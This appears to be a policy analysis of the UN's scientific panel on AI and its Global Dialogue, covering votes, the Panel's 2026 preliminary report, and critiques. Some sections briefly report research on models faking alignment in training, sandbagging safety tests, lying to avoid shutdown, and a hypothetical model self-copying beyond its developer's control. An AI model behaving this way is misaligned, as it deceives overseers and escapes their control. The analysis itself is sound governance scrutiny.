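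The charge that the Panel is a regulator does not fit its role. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), says the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The United States made a better objection in its feedback to the Advisory Body, that a panel's conclusions would depend on which experts the UN chose. In the Assembly, it objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but the UN's summary of the meeting does not record it making that earlier argument.

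The United States had also let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote six months earlier, though it was willing to stand alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, at the same meeting, the United States forced a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against. Its opposition to the Panel therefore either grew stronger over the winter or had more to do with the Panel's members than with the idea of a panel.

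Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not object to one without withholding support from the rest.

American opposition matters more than the lopsided vote would indicate, because most of the companies whose systems the Panel needs to understand are American. The Panel found that even government experts mostly see the safety tests that developers choose to share, and a supportive American government could have encouraged companies to share more. Two Americans do serve on the Panel, the maximum for any nationality.

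The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded. Fifteen are from WEOG countries, a smaller share than in the Pulse Check. Eight are from Africa and two are from India and Pakistan. The AGI panel had no members from these regions.

### What the Panel's first report rests on

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the IPCC spends six to seven years on each assessment, which leaves time for outsiders to review the drafts. The Panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the preliminary report is out. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

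The report reviews evidence from many fields, including benchmark scores, medical and educational trials, labour statistics and court cases. It lists 386 references, though some works appear more than once. The Panel does not explain how it searched for and chose studies, and it does not rate its confidence in each finding as the IPCC does. The Panel's members expressed "broad consensus", so readers cannot tell which conclusions some of them doubted.

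The Panel's report shows signs of haste. It says in one place that most targets of deepfake pornography are women, and in another that 99% of all deepfake videos target women and girls. The 99% figure probably applies only to pornography, since the report describes many fake videos and recordings of politicians. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the body gives the year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions, but outside reviewers would probably have caught both.

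#### Loss of control

The Panel firmly concludes that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk. One reason is that a model may act during training as if it shared its developers' goals, or behave differently when it detects a safety test.

The Panel also describes a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human experts when the work took up to two hours, but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The Panel adds that AI reportedly generates 75% of developers' new code, though its source is the head of one company, Google. Some forecasters expect the loop to speed up progress, and people may find it harder to control systems that could eventually outsmart them.

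The Panel's conclusion about loss of control is probably right, since more recent evidence than it cites supports it, but its references are weak. The main passage on loss of control has no references. The Panel cites one paper from 2015, long before today's AI agents existed, for its statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped. It cites a research survey from 2024 for its statement about models that lie to avoid being shut down. An official who followed up these references would learn little about the systems now in use.

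The Panel does not define loss of control or estimate how likely it is. The term could cover anything from an agent that deletes someone's emails to a system that nobody can ever switch off. The report warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and of mistakes that people cannot always reverse, but it does not discuss extinction. The AGI panel went further in 2025, although Bengio served on both panels.

#### Concentration of power

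The Panel has much better data on the concentration of AI. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. At several steps in the supply chain, including AI chip design, one company has at least 80% of the world market.

These figures show who can build advanced AI, but they are weaker evidence of what the builders will do with that advantage, so the Panel relies more on argument there. It expects that dominant companies could charge high prices, that governments which tax wages could lose revenue if income shifts to the owners of AI, and that concentration in AI could help authoritarian rulers. All three outcomes are plausible, but market share alone is not enough to infer any of them.

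The Panel also acknowledges a risk in the main remedy for dependence on foreign companies, which is to use models whose trained weights have been published. Other countries can adapt these models, and nobody can cut off their access. But a company that publishes its model's weights has almost no means of stopping misuse, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A government that wants to reduce its dependence may therefore have to accept a greater risk of cyberattacks.

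#### Systemic risk

The Panel uses "systemic risk" in two ways. In a passage on AI agents, the term refers to failures that arise when several agents interact, such as collusion or conflict. This is close to UNDRR's meaning, and the Panel adds that testing one agent at a time cannot detect such failures. Elsewhere the Panel calls sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm their beliefs, a systemic risk. There the term seems to mean only that the problem is widespread and serious.

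The Panel reports that the three largest providers have more than 60% of the world's cloud market, and notes briefly that concentration creates reliability problems. But it discusses concentration mainly as a matter of prices, political power and national independence. It does not analyse the danger that the cloud outage illustrates, or estimate how many hospitals or power grids would stop working if one of those providers failed. UNDRR's methods would have been useful for making that estimate.

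### How the Panel's method differs from a survey

The Panel does not cite any Global Risk Report, the Pulse Check or UNDRR, though it does cite UN bodies on children, trade and human rights. It names the Advisory Body's final report once, to support the premise that the UN is the leading forum for risks that cross borders. Staff from several UN agencies served as rapporteurs, but none came from UNDRR.

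The Panel had good reason to leave out the two surveys. It had to report what research shows about AI, and an importance score of 31.0 is evidence of what respondents think. The Panel did use expert opinion that could be checked against later statistics. For example, it cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters estimated how much AI would add to productivity growth in the United States by 2030. Their median estimate was about 1.2% a year.

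Readers can also check the sources behind a scientific assessment. They can look up the 2015 paper, for example, and decide that it does not support a claim about current AI. They cannot look up why several hundred survey respondents rated AI 5 and not 6. Respondents can also rate a risk they know nothing about, whereas the Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how far AI helps non-state actors to create biological weapons.

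But the Panel's method does not produce a ranking. The Panel said it had concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without explaining how it identified them. That choice reflects the judgement of 40 people, much like the results of a survey, but people who run surveys publish the questions and totals. The report would give little help to a finance minister who had to choose just two AI risks to address.

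The contrast is clearest for autonomous AI, which ranked near the bottom of the Pulse Check but features prominently in the Panel's report. One reason is that there was much less evidence about AI agents in May 2024. Another is that the Panel could report that control methods are inadequate without deciding whether serious harm would follow within 18 months.

Guterres again claimed more than the evidence showed. At the launch he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), and told governments not to wait. The Panel, however, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either decide now with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. This is a good argument for acting early, but it depends on how much people still do not know.

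### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives a lower count of 2,200. The dialogue included many countries that had been absent from earlier talks on AI, although at least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

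Before the meeting, organisers spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This is probably the most useful result of the consultations, because governments decide what the UN does. Their ranking also fits the Compact, which includes several AI commitments about sharing skills, money and technology.

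A country without people who can test a model has to build capacity before it can do much about safety, so the ranking does not show that governments consider AI safe. The ranking still matters when money is short, because capacity-building includes training farmers to use AI as well as training officials to inspect it.

Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, had hoped that the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", ITU (2026) reports, a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. What it produced was a summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

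- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills shape which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Hardly any government would disagree with these points, which do not commit governments to anything. The points do not include loss of control, on which the Panel had just reported. Guterres made more specific proposals of his own in Geneva, including a pledge on child safety and a target for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate.

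The United States took part at working level despite its vote in February, and an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues also describe two competing ventures that grew just beforehand or in the following weeks. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI reached 24 signatories. The UN has far more members than either, but the two countries that build most advanced AI are putting much of their effort into work outside it.

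The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, governments may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. They have chosen venues for the Dialogue only through 2027, but the Panel's members are appointed until February 2029.

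Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the review will take place under a Secretary-General who did not create the bodies. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw this change of leadership as one reason it is unclear what happens next. Several others were more positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

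### Would the UN's plan for global shocks cover an AI emergency?

The global dialogue meets once a year and the scientific panel reviews published research, so neither would be of much use in an emergency. The closest thing to an emergency measure that governments have adopted is Action 54 of the Pact for the Future, which deals with complex global shocks and does not mention AI.

A cloud outage that lasted for weeks on several continents would count as such a shock, but a near miss would not, because the definition is based on consequences. If a company discovered that one of its models had copied itself to servers outside its control but had done no damage yet, other governments would need to know immediately, while they could still look for the copies. But there would be no disruption for the UN to respond to, so the definition would apply too late for this kind of danger.

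Even if an AI failure met the definition, it would not automatically trigger a UN response, because governments did not grant the Secretary-General the standing authority he wanted. UN agencies could deal with many of the effects, for instance by getting medicines to hospitals or food to cities where payments had stopped, but none has the authority to inspect the model that caused the failure or order a company to switch it off.

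Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can already bring any threat to international peace and security before the Security Council, which can adopt decisions that bind all states. The exclusion of military AI would not apply there. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Council could therefore act against the wishes of most governments, but probably not those of the United States or China, whose help it would need.

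In practice, that leaves the UN to coordinate. To do so, its procedures for global shocks should at least list whom to call, including at the company.

### Criticisms of the new bodies

#### No power to enforce

The most common complaint is that neither body can enforce anything. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments need to implement their commitments, with money and measurable progress. So far there is little to measure, because the co-chairs' four points contain no targets.

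The defence of the Panel's lack of power is that it protects the Panel's scientific neutrality. Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This defence is convincing, since governments would fight over the wording of any finding they expected to bind them. It does not justify the Dialogue's lack of power, because the Dialogue is a political body with no scientific neutrality to protect.

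The Panel did not keep strictly to its rule, either. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that the proposed Global Fund on AI "may help", and that a UN platform is a promising place for developers and governments to talk. Most readers would call these statements mild recommendations. India had already told the Assembly in June that the Panel's work must stay within the agreed mandate (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

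#### Independence and money

Those passages also matter for the Panel's independence, because a UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat and two of the passages support ideas that would give the UN a larger role. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

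The Panel has some safeguards. Its members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and the people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. But outsiders cannot easily check whether these safeguards work. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain asked them to publish rules on how they use evidence and settle disagreements, but the preliminary report contains none. Publishing these rules and the members' conflict-of-interest declarations would take little effort and answer much of the criticism.

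Funding is a related weakness. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", meaning without new money from the UN's budget, and invited donations. The Panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, and says the Panel could not have done its work without its donors. With so few donors, the loss of one could disrupt the next report. A regular budget would be safer, but the United States, the largest contributor to the UN's budget, opposes the Panel.

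#### Too close to the companies, or too easy on them?

Two critics are more concerned with the companies that build AI. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) contends that the UN is reinforcing the concentration the Panel warns about. A commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July fits his complaint, since its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The UN can hardly discuss advanced AI without the companies that make it, but seats on the commission also give them a say in which problems it takes up. The Panel is not part of that commission.

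In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to how the report treats responsibility, although he calls one passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions sensible. Some of the Panel's wording is open to this objection, such as its statement that models might "autonomously choose" to do worse on safety tests. That may be a fair description of what a model does, but it should not replace an account of the role of the developers, who trained the model and decided to release it.

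#### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

The Panel's work also partly overlaps with an existing assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the report series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and Balaraman Ravindran of India has worked on both. The Panel relies on the Safety Report in several places, including for the evidence dilemma.

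The Panel answers that it has a standing UN mandate and covers a wider range of subjects. These include agriculture, education, children's rights and the many languages that AI systems handle badly, which a report on safety would mostly leave out. For example, the Panel points out that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The General Assembly also appointed the Panel's members, so a government that had no part in the Bletchley process has more reason to trust its findings.

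The Panel's work therefore overlaps with the Safety Report less than it appears to, but the Panel has not taken full advantage of the difference. On loss of control, it repeats general conclusions and cites weaker references than it could have found in the Safety Report. It could leave the detailed review of technical risks to that report and examine what those risks mean for countries that import nearly all their AI. For example, it could examine which public services depend on a foreign model and who could keep them running if the model failed.
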